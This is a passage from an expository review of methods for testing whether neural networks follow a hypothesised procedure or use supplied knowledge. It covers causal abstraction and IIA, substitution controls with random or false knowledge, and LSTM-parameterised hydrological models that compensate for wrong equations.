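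The coordinate $u$ equals $a+b$ for every input. In the earlier example, swapping $u$ changes it from 3 to 9 and leaves $v=3$ and $w=1$. Converting back gives $h_2 = u-w+v = 11$, so the network returns 1 + 11 = 12, as specified. In general, the output after a swap is $u+v$, so the IIA is 100%. But swapping the activation $h_2$ directly still gives 13. The mapping, not the network, calculates $a+b$, using an activation that the network ignores.

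Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this problem is general if the investigator may use any invertible mapping, including non-linear ones. A mapping then exists that matches a network perfectly to any procedure for the same task, under five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for texts and digital images.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
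- In every layer, each possible output has some pattern of activations that produces it.
- The network has enough activations, in a suitable order, to give every variable of the procedure its own site.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers swaps whose values come from actual inputs, the kind investigators normally test. Roughly, the proof works because the activations identify the input. A sufficiently complicated mapping can therefore assign to each pair of base and source inputs activations that produce the result the procedure requires.

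The result can fail without the second assumption. If the hidden layer in the example contained only $a$ and $b+c$, the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (1, 3, 2) would produce the same activations. But $S$ is 3 for one and 4 for the other, so no mapping could give the right result for both sources. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random initial weights almost surely satisfy this assumption if the computer stores numbers with unlimited precision. They acknowledge that the third assumption can fail in theory for models with large vocabularies, although language models seem able to produce all their outputs in practice.

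Their experiments show that a computer can sometimes find such mappings. On the hierarchical equality task, they compared rotations with non-linear mappings made from an invertible neural network. With rotations, the IIA fell sharply in the last of three layers, which might suggest that the intermediate answers had become inaccessible there, but with the non-linear mappings it was nearly perfect in every layer. Even in a network with random weights, the most flexible mapping reached an IIA above 80%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

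They also tested language models from the Pythia family on sentences such as "Anna and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave the bag to", which should continue with "Anna". The proposed procedure has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. Swapping its value should therefore change the answer to the other name. The non-linear mappings reached perfect IIA in untrained models of every size, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer mapping matched it to the procedure almost perfectly throughout training.

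An untrained model has no procedure for choosing the right name, so the mapping must have supplied that procedure. These models also violate the fifth assumption, so the problem occurs even in cases the theorem doesn't cover. With rotations, by contrast, IIA rose roughly with the model's own accuracy and approached 100% only in the fully trained model.

### Replies to the objection

The theorem guarantees that a mapping exists, but not that an investigator can find it or that it will work on new inputs. On hierarchical equality, Sutter and colleagues tested a procedure that copies the first object and then computes the answer in one step. Its IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of mapping, which they attribute to the limited capacity of their non-linear mappings. On the sentences with names, the mappings failed when the test sentences used names absent from their training data, which is good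 evidence that the mappings had partly memorised the names.

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and agree that such a network implements the procedure in a minimal sense, since the mapping gives an investigator complete control over the answers the procedure describes. But they argue that this is often a poor explanation. People usually want to know what a network will do on untested inputs, and a mapping that works only on the tested inputs cannot help with this. If a network really compares two relations, for example, the same sites should also work for objects that the search did not include.

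There is some evidence that simpler mappings can pass this test. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied the method to the language model Alpaca on the task of deciding whether a price lies between two numbers. Geiger and colleagues cite later work in which Huang and colleagues changed details such as the currency and found that causal variables located with linear mappings helped predict when a model would answer correctly.

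This suggests restricting the search to linear mappings or rotations, as most studies already do. But the restriction needs its own justification, because it assumes that the network stores the variables linearly. Geiger and colleagues point to small recurrent networks that store sequences of symbols non-linearly, so a linear search could miss a procedure that a network follows.

Linear mappings can also create false matches, as in the example with $h_3$. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can happen whenever one direction in the activations separates two groups of inputs clearly enough and another direction controls the output. The mapping connects the two directions, even if the network does not. The paper also proves a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

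To demonstrate the problem, they specified an absurd grammar rule in which a male subject takes a singular verb and a female subject a plural one, as in "the woman are". Neither English nor the language model they tested follows this rule. They still found a mapping under which swapping the subject's gender strongly affected whether the model preferred a singular or plural verb. The mapping was a rotation followed by a linear transformation of only two coordinates.

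The other example uses a more plausible specification, the carried 1 in the schoolbook method. For the base 27 + 64 and the source 18 + 11, the source has no carry, so replacing the base's carry with the source's should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find this variable in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that answers over 99% of such sums correctly, but the slightly more flexible mapping found a site that appeared to work.

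Sutter and colleagues checked whether the model depends on this site. Removing its two dimensions lowered accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13 points. This drop is slightly larger than for random pairs but far too small for a step on which many answers should depend. The researchers acknowledge that other parts of the model could have compensated for the loss. More tellingly, the same signal could also change the answer by amounts other than 10, which a real carry cannot do.

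They also plotted the model's outputs for different positions in the two dimensions. When they mapped subject-verb agreement, a rule that the model does follow, the singular and plural inputs already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. For the carried 1, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer. This check helps distinguish a variable the network uses from two unrelated signals that the mapping has joined.

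A high IIA therefore needs controls, as a readout probe does. The investigator can run the same search on an untrained network, and can also run it with a deliberately wrong procedure.

### Testing the tests on known procedures

Nobody knows the true procedure that an ordinary trained network follows, so it is hard to tell whether a test's result is correct. Researchers avoid this problem by building networks that follow a chosen procedure. For example, the compiler Tracr translates a short program into the exact weights of a transformer.

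In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark of ten systems with known explanations, including a Tracr transformer, simulated gases, electronic circuits and a historical computer processor. For each system, they supplied a correct explanation, the mapping to the system's parts, and broken versions that a good test should reject. They compared more than 30 measures, and those based on causal abstraction separated correct from broken explanations most reliably.

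IIA did less well in six additional experiments with small causal models. Each model contained a fault that ordinary outputs could not reveal or that appeared only under particular interventions, and IIA detected two of the six. It missed the others partly because it compares only final outputs, which can hide errors in intermediate variables, and does not disturb the parts of the system that the explanation leaves out.

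The second omission matters when the network receives unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a network returns $S+c+g$, where $g$ is an activation that is zero for every tested input. Every swap of $S$ gives the specified result because $g$ remains zero. But if an unusual input makes $g$ equal to 5, the sum will be wrong by 5. Setting $g$ to random values would reveal that the output depends on $g$ before such an input occurs.

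Méloux and colleagues therefore propose the causal abstraction error, a measure that changes several variables at once and adds random disturbances to the parts the explanation leaves out. It detected all six faults, while a version without the disturbances missed two. Detecting all six is encouraging but not very surprising, since the same researchers designed the measure and the faults.

They also examined how many interventions it takes to detect a rare error. Their Tracr transformers ranked the numbers in a sequence by size, and a false explanation gave the first number the wrong rank whenever it was the smallest. For a sequence of 15 numbers, this happens in one of 15 random cases. The number of interventions needed for a 95% chance of detection grew in proportion to the sequence's length, at a predicted rate of about 2.5 per number, or 38 for a sequence of 15. The number needed depends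 on how rare the error is, so a larger network does not by itself require more interventions.

Méloux and colleagues constructed every mapping by hand, so their benchmark does not test the search for a site. They acknowledge that their measure cannot rule out a mapping so complicated that it creates the match itself. The measure is therefore a better test of a given mapping than IIA, but it does not resolve the objection from non-linear mappings.

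### When two networks follow the same procedure

All these tests require someone to propose a procedure. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, instead ask whether two networks share a procedure, even if nobody can describe it. They call two procedures equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

Nobody can examine every such network, so the comparison uses a sample. Variants of each network are created by changing components that do not affect its behaviour on the task. The similarity of two networks is measured by how well a linear transformation can convert the activations of one into those of the other. The resulting score, congruity, is 0 if a network is consistently more similar to its own variants than to the other network, and 1 if it is closer to each equally often.

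They tested this on transformers that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. They programmed six procedures, four that sort the list and two that count its elements, and generated 100 variants of each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between variants of the same procedure. It averaged 0.43 among the four sorting procedures and was 0.01 between sorting and counting.

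The design partly explains the high scores within a procedure, because all variants of a procedure came from the same programmed network and may share features that the procedure does not require. The sorting result is more informative, since the sorting procedures came from different programmed networks and still resembled one another more than they resembled the counting procedures. The method also relies on linear transformations, so it could score two networks as different because they store the same quantities in different forms.

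In a test on language models, Sun and Toneva used the task of choosing the right name in a sentence. Earlier studies had found that models in the GPT-2 family share one procedure for this task and that Pythia models share another. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, which agrees with those studies. But the families also differ in architecture and training data, which may contribute to the low score between them.

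The most useful application to a written specification would be to program a reference network that follows it, then compare a trained network with that reference. The sorting and counting networks show that the comparison can work when people have programmed both networks. Sun and Toneva did not establish how well it works when one network has learned its procedure from data.

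## Replacing the knowledge with wrong or random knowledge

A substitution control tests whether the supplied knowledge improved the model, which is usually the reason for supplying it. It compares three versions of the model: one with the correct knowledge, one with altered knowledge of the same size and form, and one with none. The control does not require access to the network's activations. Interventions on those activations show how the network computes an answer, but not whether the knowledge helped.

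Suppose a network predicts the flow at 50 gauges on a river and its tributaries. The designers supply a map of the river, and the network passes information only from each gauge to the next one downstream. The altered version has the same number of connections, but between randomly chosen gauges. The version without a map connects every gauge to every other. The scores are Nash-Sutcliffe efficiencies.

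| Test data | Correct map | Random map | No map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary years | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Storms over a single tributary | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

In ordinary years, the correct map and the random map both bring a gain of 0.06 over no map, so the gain does not come from knowing where the water flows. Comparing only the correct map with no map would not have shown this. A more likely cause is that a network with fewer connections has fewer weights to overfit with. Most storms also cover the whole region, so all the gauges rise together and almost any of them is informative about the others.

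The conclusion changes for storms over a single tributary, which are absent from the training data. For these storms, the correct map beats the random one by 0.17, while the random map beats no map by only 0.02, so most of the gain comes from the map's content. Equal scores for the two maps in ordinary years show only that the content does not help in those years. The control should therefore include unfamiliar conditions, such as the warmer air in the tests of river models.

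Investigators also need to compare these differences with the variation between training runs, and to try more than one random alteration. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) uses 999 altered versions of a network of gene regulation to test whether a model's results agree with the true one. If $k$ of the altered networks agree with the results at least as well as the true network does, then

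$$p = \frac{1+k}{1000}$$

A small $p$ means that random networks rarely agree as well.

The score must not depend on the knowledge the investigator is replacing. In *Silent Failures in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, McShannon and Dietrich (2026) trained PINNs on equations with deliberately wrong parameters. The training loss was as low as with the correct parameters, or lower, although the solutions differed by up to 71%. Each loss measures how well the network satisfies the equation it was given, so it cannot be used to tell whether that equation is wrong.

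### Knowledge graphs altered after training

A knowledge graph stores facts as labelled connections between things, such as "child, at location, classroom". In *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested whether question-answering models and recommender systems use such facts. They trained each model with the original graph, froze its weights, altered the whole graph and measured its score again. Some alterations gave each connection an implausible label, some redirected each connection to an unrelated thing, and some deleted all but ten connections.

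The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the question-answering model MHGRN on two sets of questions. For the recommenders KGCN and RippleNet, it gives the chance, in percent, that the system ranks a film the user chose above one they did not. The model without a graph was trained separately.

| Model and data | Original graph | Implausible labels | Redirected connections | Nearly all deleted | No graph |
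|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHGRN, CommonsenseQA | 57.2 | 52.2 | 52.2 | 51.0 | 53.4 |
| MHGRN, OpenBookQA | 68.0 | 67.6 | 67.0 | 67.6 | 62.0 |
| KGCN, MovieLens | 96.6 | 96.5 | 96.2 | 90.4 | 91.3 |
| RippleNet, MovieLens | 97.5 | 97.5 | 93.4 | 90.2 | 91.3 |

Raman and colleagues conclude that these models do not use the graph as a person would. The evidence differs between the table's rows. On CommonsenseQA, the alterations in the table removed the entire gain, so the model depended on the facts. Another method kept accuracy at 55.5%, but it used a program that was rewarded for accuracy as it searched for implausible labels. Such a search can leave useful information in a graph that looks like nonsense to people.

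On OpenBookQA, the model kept nearly all of its gain with only ten connections left, so it hardly used the facts when answering. When Raman and colleagues replaced the graph component's output with zeros, accuracy was still 66.4%, well above the 62.0% of the model without a graph. Training with the graph component may have improved the rest of the model. Testing whether true facts were necessary for that improvement would require training a model with a false graph from the start.

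Neither recommender used the labels. RippleNet lost about two thirds of its gain when the connections were changed, while KGCN lost almost nothing until they were removed. *KG4RecEval* (Zhang and Wang, 2024) later reported similar results on four datasets. Removing, distorting or reducing the graph did not necessarily lower a recommender's accuracy, even for new users, about whom the system has little other information.

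### Taking a Hamiltonian network apart

Built-in knowledge often combines several assumptions, and replacing them all at once cannot show which one helps. A Hamiltonian neural network is a good example. It learns a single function $H$, the energy of a mechanical system with positions $q$ and momenta $p$, and calculates the motion from the slopes of that function:

$$\frac{dq}{dt} = \frac{\partial H}{\partial p}, \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = -\frac{\partial H}{\partial q}$$

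Hamiltonian neural networks often predict motion better than a neural ODE, which learns the rates of change directly. The usual explanation was that they conserve energy. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) tested this explanation in *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, using simulated pendulums and predictions 20 times longer than the training sequences.

A Hamiltonian network conserves the energy function it has learned, but this function may differ from the true energy. The predicted motion depends only on the slopes of $H$, and small errors in the slopes can add up to a large error in $H$. In the experiments, the error in the true energy grew over time for both Hamiltonian and non-Hamiltonian networks. Networks that predicted the motion equally well also violated energy conservation by about the same amount, whether or not they were Hamiltonian.

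Hamiltonian motion is also symplectic, which implies that a group of nearby states keeps its total volume as it moves. Gruver and colleagues trained a neural ODE with a penalty for violating this property. The benefit was negligible, even when the penalty made the violations very small.

They then gave the neural ODE only the rule that velocity is the rate of change of position, so it had to learn just the acceleration. This rule accounted for most of the Hamiltonian network's advantage. The Hamiltonian network still did better on pendulums described by angles, where the energy formula is much shorter than the acceleration formula and therefore easier to learn.

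The distinction mattered on simulated robots, whose energy changes through motors and contact with the ground. The Hamiltonian network did worse there than a plain neural ODE, and the neural ODE with the velocity rule did best. On two of three other mechanical systems, however, the plain neural ODE had the lowest error.

### Shuffled biological pathways

A biological pathway is a group of genes or proteins that work together in a cell. In a pathway-based network, hidden units represent genes and pathways, and two units are connected only if a database links them. Researchers often treat the most important units in the trained network as clues to the causes of a disease.

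Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023), in *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, examined the importance scores of units in P-NET, a network that predicts from 1,013 patients' genetic data whether prostate cancer has spread. They kept the pathways but assigned the outcomes to patients at random. The retrained networks predicted new cases no better than chance, as expected, but their units' importance scores still correlated at 0.48 with those in the original networks. A unit's importance therefore depends partly on its position in the network, and units that receive information from many others tend to score highly whatever the data.

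Esser-Skala and Fortelny corrected for this by subtracting the scores obtained with random outcomes. Correlations between the importance scores for four types of cancer ranged from 0.55 to 0.83 before the correction and from −0.02 to 0.47 after it. This drop is consistent with removing a shared bias, but the correction may also penalise well-connected genes that really matter. TP53, one of the best-known cancer genes, received a negative score.

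Random outcomes test the interpretation of a network, but not whether the pathways improve its predictions. *Sparsity is All You Need* (Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues, 2025) tested this by retraining 15 pathway-based models with the same number of random connections or random gene groups, running each version 20 times. Three models did significantly better with random pathways, by 0.005 to 0.013 on their respective scores, and the other 12 showed no significant difference. DeepKEGG, a model that predicts cancer recurrence, had 21 known tumour-related features among its top 100 with real pathways and 20 with random ones, so finding familiar disease genes is poor evidence that a model has used its pathways.

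Some of these comparisons could have missed a real benefit. PASNet's scores, for example, had a standard deviation of about 0.067 across runs. If the two versions varied independently, 20 runs could not reliably detect a difference smaller than about 0.04. The result for Cox-PASNet is much more reliable, because it scored 0.672 in both versions with a standard deviation of 0.002.

Caranzano and colleagues attribute the benefit of pathways to sparsity, or having few connections. Equal scores for real and random pathways do not establish this without a comparison with denser networks. In five models, they removed between 60% and 99% of the connections at random. Removing the share set by the database was never significantly better than removing the best alternative share, and it was worse in two models. However, the best alternative was chosen on the test data, which favours the alternatives.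 All the tests used random splits of the same datasets, like the ordinary years in the river example, so real pathways might still help with patients from another hospital.

### When correct knowledge wins

The control can also show that correct knowledge clearly helps. In *The Mechanism Matters*, Syed (2026) trained a program to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. A knowledge graph supplied facts such as "key opens door". In one version, the graph determined which objects the program could pick up or open. In another, it gave the program extra reward for progress, such as picking up the key. The table gives the reward during training, averaged over 30 runs. This average is higher when the program learns faster.

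| Use of the graph | Correct graph | Shuffled graph | No graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidding actions | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Extra reward | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.39 |

The shuffled graph had the same number of facts but connected the wrong things. Most of the benefit therefore came from the content of the facts, which is expected in a task that requires exactly the facts in the original graph.

Syed also replaced only the three essential facts with false ones. When the graph forbade actions, the score was 0.75 with the correct facts, 0.39 with no graph and 0.00 with the false facts. The correct facts therefore raised the score by 0.36, while the false facts, which blocked 82% of the opportunities to take the key or open the door, lowered it by 0.39. The gap of 0.75 between correct and false facts overstates the benefit of correct knowledge because it includes both effects, and an investigator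 needs the no-graph score to separate them. False facts did little harm when they only affected the extra reward.

This result did not carry over to a medical task. On records from 16,912 intensive-care stays of patients with sepsis, the estimated value of the treatment policy was 8.87 with extra reward from a medical graph and 8.83 without a graph, each with an uncertainty of about 0.28. Syed notes that the graph connected only three of the five essential concepts, so the knowledge may have been too incomplete to help.

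Whether correct knowledge helps also depends on the task. *Competitive interactions shape mammalian brain network dynamics and computation* fits models of brain activity whose connections start from measured anatomy. Comparisons with models that start from altered anatomy and are fitted the same way indicate that both the location and the strength of the true connections improve the fit. *Evolving reservoir computers reveal bidirectional coupling between predictive power and emergent dynamics* uses human brain wiring in networks that predict time series and finds no significant advantage over random wiring in six tasks. These results are compatible because a brain's wiring constrains its own activity but need not help predict other time series.

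### What the altered version still contains

An unfair control can make a benefit appear where there is none. Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, compared two networks that detect the direction of a moving edge, one with the wiring of a fly's visual system and the other with random wiring. After five training steps, the loss was 0.514 with the fly's wiring and 0.698 with the random wiring. But both networks had started from weights already trained on the fly's wiring. When they started from the same random weights, the difference shrank to 0.002, and the random wiring had the lower loss.

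The fly network still had slightly lower activity, but this difference disappeared when Dhiman used a control that kept each unit's original number of incoming and outgoing connections. This control is stricter because it removes differences that come only from having well-connected units. However, it also preserves part of the knowledge, since which units are well connected is a fact about the fly.

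The alteration was also weak. Dhiman made 250,000 swaps in a network with about 1.5 million connections. Each swap exchanged the targets of two connections, so at least two thirds of the connections were unchanged. The networks had also barely learned the task. If the loss is averaged over the two coordinates of the direction, as is usual, a network that always returned zero would have a loss of 0.5. The experiment explains the original advantage well, but provides little evidence about whether the wiring helps a fully trained network.

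Researchers can measure how much of the knowledge is still true after they alter it. Raman and colleagues used a separate model to rate the plausibility of each fact from 0 to 1. For CommonsenseQA, the average rating was 0.94 in the original graph, 0.83 after they swapped labels at random and 0.33 after they chose implausible labels. An alteration can also remove knowledge instead of making it false. *RAGStress* (2026), which compares language models with correct, corrupted and no retrieved documents, records how often the search finds nothing, because in those cases the corrupted condition is the same as having no knowledge.

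Altering the knowledge after training, with the weights frozen, tests whether the model depends on it, while altering it before training tests whether correct knowledge leads to a better model. Nordenstorm, Baghdassarian and colleagues (2026), in *Biologically informed neural network models are robust to spurious interactions via self-pruning*, report that such networks can prune false connections. A network trained with partly false knowledge may therefore do well because it has learned to ignore the errors.

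The two tests can disagree even when the model applies the knowledge to every input. Suppose the taxi network applies its tariff of €4 plus €2 per kilometre and returns €24 for a 10-kilometre trip. If the firm changes the rate to €5 after training, the frozen network returns €54, which shows that it depends on the rate. But if the firm trains a new network with the false €5 rate on the same receipts, the network can learn an internal distance of 4 instead of 10 and still return €24. The correct and false rates then score alike because the learned part has compensated for the error. The same can happen in hybrid river models, such as the deliberately unphysical "Nonsense" model.

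## Hybrid models whose learned part overrides the physical part

The learned part of a hybrid model can compensate for wrong equations, as in rainfall-runoff models where an LSTM sets the parameters of simple water stores. *To bucket or not to bucket?* (Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues, 2024) tested such models with realistic and unrealistic stores. In February 2026, Álvarez Chaves and colleagues presented a way to measure how much the LSTM compensates for the equations.

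### A store with an adjustable drain

The simplest physical part is a single store that holds $S$ millimetres of water:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = P - \alpha E - Q, \qquad Q = \frac{S}{k}$$

Here $P$ is the rain, $E$ the evaporative demand, $\alpha$ a correction factor and $Q$ the flow in the river. The recession parameter $k$ sets how slowly the store drains. In a traditional model, $k$ and $\alpha$ are constants that a hydrologist calibrates. In the hybrid model, an LSTM takes the past weather and about 20 fixed properties of the catchment as input and outputs new values of $k$ and $\alpha$ for every day. The equations then calculate the flow. Training compares only this flow with measurements and changes only the LSTM's weights.

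The equations conserve water, but they hardly restrict the flow on any one day. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues let $k$ range from 1 to 500 days, so a store holding 100 mm can produce any flow between 0.2 and 100 mm a day. To produce a flow $Q$, the network only has to return $k = S/Q$. It does not receive the storage $S$ as an input, but it can estimate it from the same weather. Conservation does limit the total flow over months and years, although the network still has some freedom because $\alpha$ can range from 0 to 1.5.

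### Three structures for British rivers

Both studies used CAMELS-GB, a dataset of daily weather and river flow for 671 basins in Great Britain, and coupled an LSTM to three structures. The Simple Hydrological Model (SHM) is a conventional model with eight parameters and separate stores for snow, soil water, fast flow, interflow (water that moves sideways through the soil) and baseflow (slow groundwater). The Bucket model has only one store. The third structure, Nonsense, is deliberately wrong. Rain enters the baseflow store first, and the water then moves up through the interflow store into the soil before reaching the river. Nonsense serves as a substitution control in which the false structure still conserves water.

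The table gives the median Nash-Sutcliffe efficiencies from the 2026 study. A pure LSTM, which predicts the flow without any stores, reached 0.865.

| Structure | Fixed parameters | Parameters set daily by an LSTM | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHM | 0.747 | 0.839 | 0.092 |
| Bucket | 0.582 | 0.852 | 0.270 |
| Nonsense | 0.511 | 0.801 | 0.290 |

With fixed parameters, the structures score in the order a hydrologist would expect. When an LSTM sets the parameters, most of the differences disappear, the single bucket overtakes the conventional model, and even Nonsense scores higher than the conventional model did with fixed parameters. None of the hybrids matches the pure LSTM. A hybrid model's high score is therefore almost no evidence that its physical structure is right.

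The fixed-parameter models in this table may score lower than they could, because Álvarez Chaves and colleagues trained them on all basins together. In the 2024 study, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues calibrated SHM separately for each basin, but this raised its median only to 0.76. They also repeated the comparison on 60 basins with little human influence, because none of the model structures represented reservoirs or withdrawals. The pattern was the same. The pure LSTM and the hybrid with a single bucket both scored 0.88, the hybrid with SHM scored 0.87, and the hybrid with Nonsense scored 0.82.

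The physical part's water balance still constrains the hybrid, even where the learned part overrides the rest of the physical structure. In the 2024 study, the pure LSTM scored below zero in 3 of 669 basins, while the hybrid with SHM did so in 44. Of these 44 basins, 37 were also the worst for SHM alone, which suggests faulty data on rain or evaporation. A pure LSTM can make up for missing rain because it does not have to conserve water, but the hybrid cannot create water that never entered its stores.

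The lower score of Nonsense may be partly due to its parameter limits rather than the order of its stores. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues found that training pushed the recession parameters of its first two stores to their lower limits, which shortens the delay in those stores as far as the limits allow. They expect that wider limits would improve the score further.

### Why soil moisture did not vindicate the structure

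A common argument for hybrid models is that their stores provide quantities they were not trained to predict. To test this, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues compared the water in the models' stores with soil moisture from ERA5-Land, a reconstruction of past land conditions. The median correlation was 0.86 for the hybrid with SHM, 0.85 for Nonsense and 0.82 for the single bucket. Because the other two structures scored almost as high, SHM's correlation is not good evidence that its soil store represents soil moisture.

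Almost any store that fills with rain and slowly empties will follow soil moisture fairly well, because soil becomes wetter when it rains and drier when evaporation is high, and every model receives the same rain and evaporative demand. SHM with fixed parameters also reached 0.86, so the LSTM did not improve the agreement. A readout probe trained on a pure LSTM did slightly better, with 0.90, but unlike the hybrids it needed soil moisture data for training.

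Correlation also doesn't measure the amount of water. A store that holds 80 mm can have the same correlation as one that holds 400 mm if they rise and fall together. A stricter test would check whether the store is unusually empty in unusually dry years, with the Nonsense model as a control.

Acuña Espinoza and colleagues still consider the hybrid with SHM partly interpretable. Its soil store correlated at 0.96 with the same store in the fixed-parameter model. Their view is plausible, but both stores are driven by the same weather, and without a comparable figure for a wrong structure, we cannot tell how much of the 0.96 the weather alone would produce.

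The parameters are more informative. In basin 15016, some followed the seasons, which makes physical sense because drier ground drains more slowly. In basin 9002, most changed rapidly from day to day. The LSTM raised SHM's score there from 0.73 to 0.90, about four times the gain in basin 15016. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues infer that the rapid changes make up for processes missing from the equations. Two basins are too few to establish this, but the idea suggests a measure.

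### Entropy as a measure of compensation

If the equations described a river perfectly, constant parameters would be enough and the LSTM would have nothing to do. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues therefore measure how much the network varies over time, using the differential entropy

$$H(X) = -\int p(x)\,\log p(x)\,dx$$

where $p$ is the probability density of the values during the test period. Suppose we scale a parameter so that its permitted range runs from 0 to 1. If its values are spread evenly over the whole range, its entropy is 0. If they are spread evenly over a tenth of the range, it is $\log 0.1$, or −2.3 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). As the parameter approaches a constant, the entropy falls towards minus infinity. Unlike many measures of spread, entropy requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution, and it can treat several parameters jointly.

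Nobody knows the density $p$, so they estimate the entropy from distances between data points, with a method by Kozachenko and Leonenko:

$$\hat H = \psi(N) - \psi(m) + \log c_d + \frac{d}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \rho_m(i)$$

Each of the $N$ days is a point in a space with one dimension for each of the $d$ quantities. Here $\rho_m(i)$ is the distance from day $i$ to its $m$-th nearest neighbour, $c_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in that space, and $\psi$ is the digamma function, which is close to a logarithm for large numbers. The estimate is lower when the points are closer together, and halving all the distances lowers it by $d \log 2$.

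This dependence on $d$ makes the entropy of the parameters misleading for comparing models with different numbers of parameters. Suppose a model has three independent parameters that each stay within 1% of their range. Each contributes −4.6 nats, for a total of −13.8. Adding a useless fourth parameter that is equally constant lowers the total to −18.4, so the larger model appears to need less compensation.

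Álvarez Chaves and colleagues solve this problem by measuring the entropy of the LSTM's hidden states instead, the activations that the network passes from one day to the next and uses to calculate the parameters. Hidden states always lie between −1 and 1, and every network in a comparison has the same number of them, so the hybrid can also be compared with a pure LSTM of the same size. They conclude that the equations made the prediction easier if the hybrid's entropy is lower than the pure LSTM's, and that the network had to counteract the equations if it is higher.

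### Recovering a known store

To test the measure, they created artificial flow data from real British weather data. The flow came from a single store with $Q = S^\beta/k$, and they set $\alpha = 0.8$, $\beta = 1.2$ and $k = 24.0$. They then trained hybrids with right and wrong equations on the artificial data. All the hybrids fitted the flow almost perfectly, so their scores did not show which ones had the right equations.

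| Equations given to the LSTM | Parameters after training | Entropy of hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| The true store | Nearly constant at 0.8, 1.2 and 24.0 | Lowest |
| The true store with an added threshold | Threshold at 0, the others nearly constant at their true values | Below the pure LSTM |
| One linear store with an overflow | Recession parameter varies | Above the pure LSTM |
| Two linear stores in a row | Both recession parameters vary | Highest |

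The added threshold is a minimum storage below which no water flows out. The true store has no such minimum, and training removed it by setting it to zero. This model had a lower entropy than the model with the true equations when entropy was measured from the parameters, which is the distortion described above. Measuring entropy from the hidden states ranked the two models correctly.

A short calculation shows why a linear store needs a changing parameter. To give the same flow as the true store, it must satisfy

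$$\frac{S}{k_t} = \frac{S^{1.2}}{24}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k_t = \frac{24}{S^{0.2}}$$

The recession parameter $k_t$ has to be 15.1 when the store holds 10 mm and 9.6 when it holds 100 mm. It must therefore be higher at low flow than at high flow, as Álvarez Chaves and colleagues observed in both models with linear stores. A modeller who saw only the good fit would think that the river drains linearly, but a plot of $k_t$ against storage would show the missing exponent.

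This is good evidence that an LSTM able to override correct equations will not necessarily do so. It recovered three parameters from flow data alone and discarded one that served no purpose. But the conditions were ideal, since the weather and flow data contained no errors. A further test, in which the rain passed through an extra store before reaching the true one, hinted at a problem. The extra store distorts the rain, yet the hidden states still had lower entropy than those of the pure LSTM.

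### Two British basins

On the real rivers, each network had 64 hidden states.

| Model | Median entropy, nats | Median efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Pure LSTM | −151.2 | 0.865 |
| Hybrid with Nonsense | −128.2 | 0.801 |
| Hybrid with SHM | −113.1 | 0.839 |
| Hybrid with Bucket | −111.0 | 0.852 |

The pure LSTM had the lowest entropy in 91% of the 671 basins, and the hybrid with SHM had the lowest in only 8. The gap of 23 nats between the pure LSTM and the hybrid with Nonsense is equivalent to stretching the distribution of the hidden states by 43% in each of the 64 dimensions. For the hybrid with a single bucket, the equivalent stretch is 87%. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues conclude that the equations usually made the task harder and that the hybrids predicted well because the LSTM compensated for the equations.

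They looked for the mechanism in basin 73014, where all the hybrids had similar scores and the one with Nonsense had the lowest entropy. With fixed parameters, Nonsense's three stores smoothed the rain so much that the model missed the shape of the floods. The LSTM removed most of this smoothing. The level of the baseflow store became almost constant, so the store released about as much water each day as it received.

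The soil store needs a different trick. In SHM, the water that leaves this store depends on how full it is:

$$q_{\text{out}} = q_{\text{in}}\left(\frac{s}{s_{\max}}\right)^{\beta}$$

If 10 mm of water arrives when the store is half full and $\beta$ is 2, 2.5 mm leaves and 7.5 mm stays. But if the network lowers the capacity $s_{\max}$ to the current content $s$, the fraction becomes 1 and all 10 mm leaves, whatever the value of $\beta$. Nonsense uses the same two parameters for its soil store. In basin 73014, the capacity followed the content closely throughout the period. The capacity averaged 83.5 mm, compared with 398.6 mm in the model with fixed parameters.

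This left essentially one store with some delay, because water can move only from one store to the next in each time step. The LSTM had turned the implausible structure into something close to the Bucket model. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues report that the recession parameter of the baseflow store rose sharply in January 2005 so that the model could match a flood peak. This explanation is unclear, because a higher value would hold water back if the outflow is the storage divided by this parameter, as in the interflow store.

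The LSTM also overrode SHM's physical structure in this basin. It left SHM's baseflow store unused and sent most of the water through the fast-flow store. SHM with fixed parameters had already predicted the river's flow well, and the hybrid's predictions looked much the same, so comparing the two flow curves would not have revealed the change.

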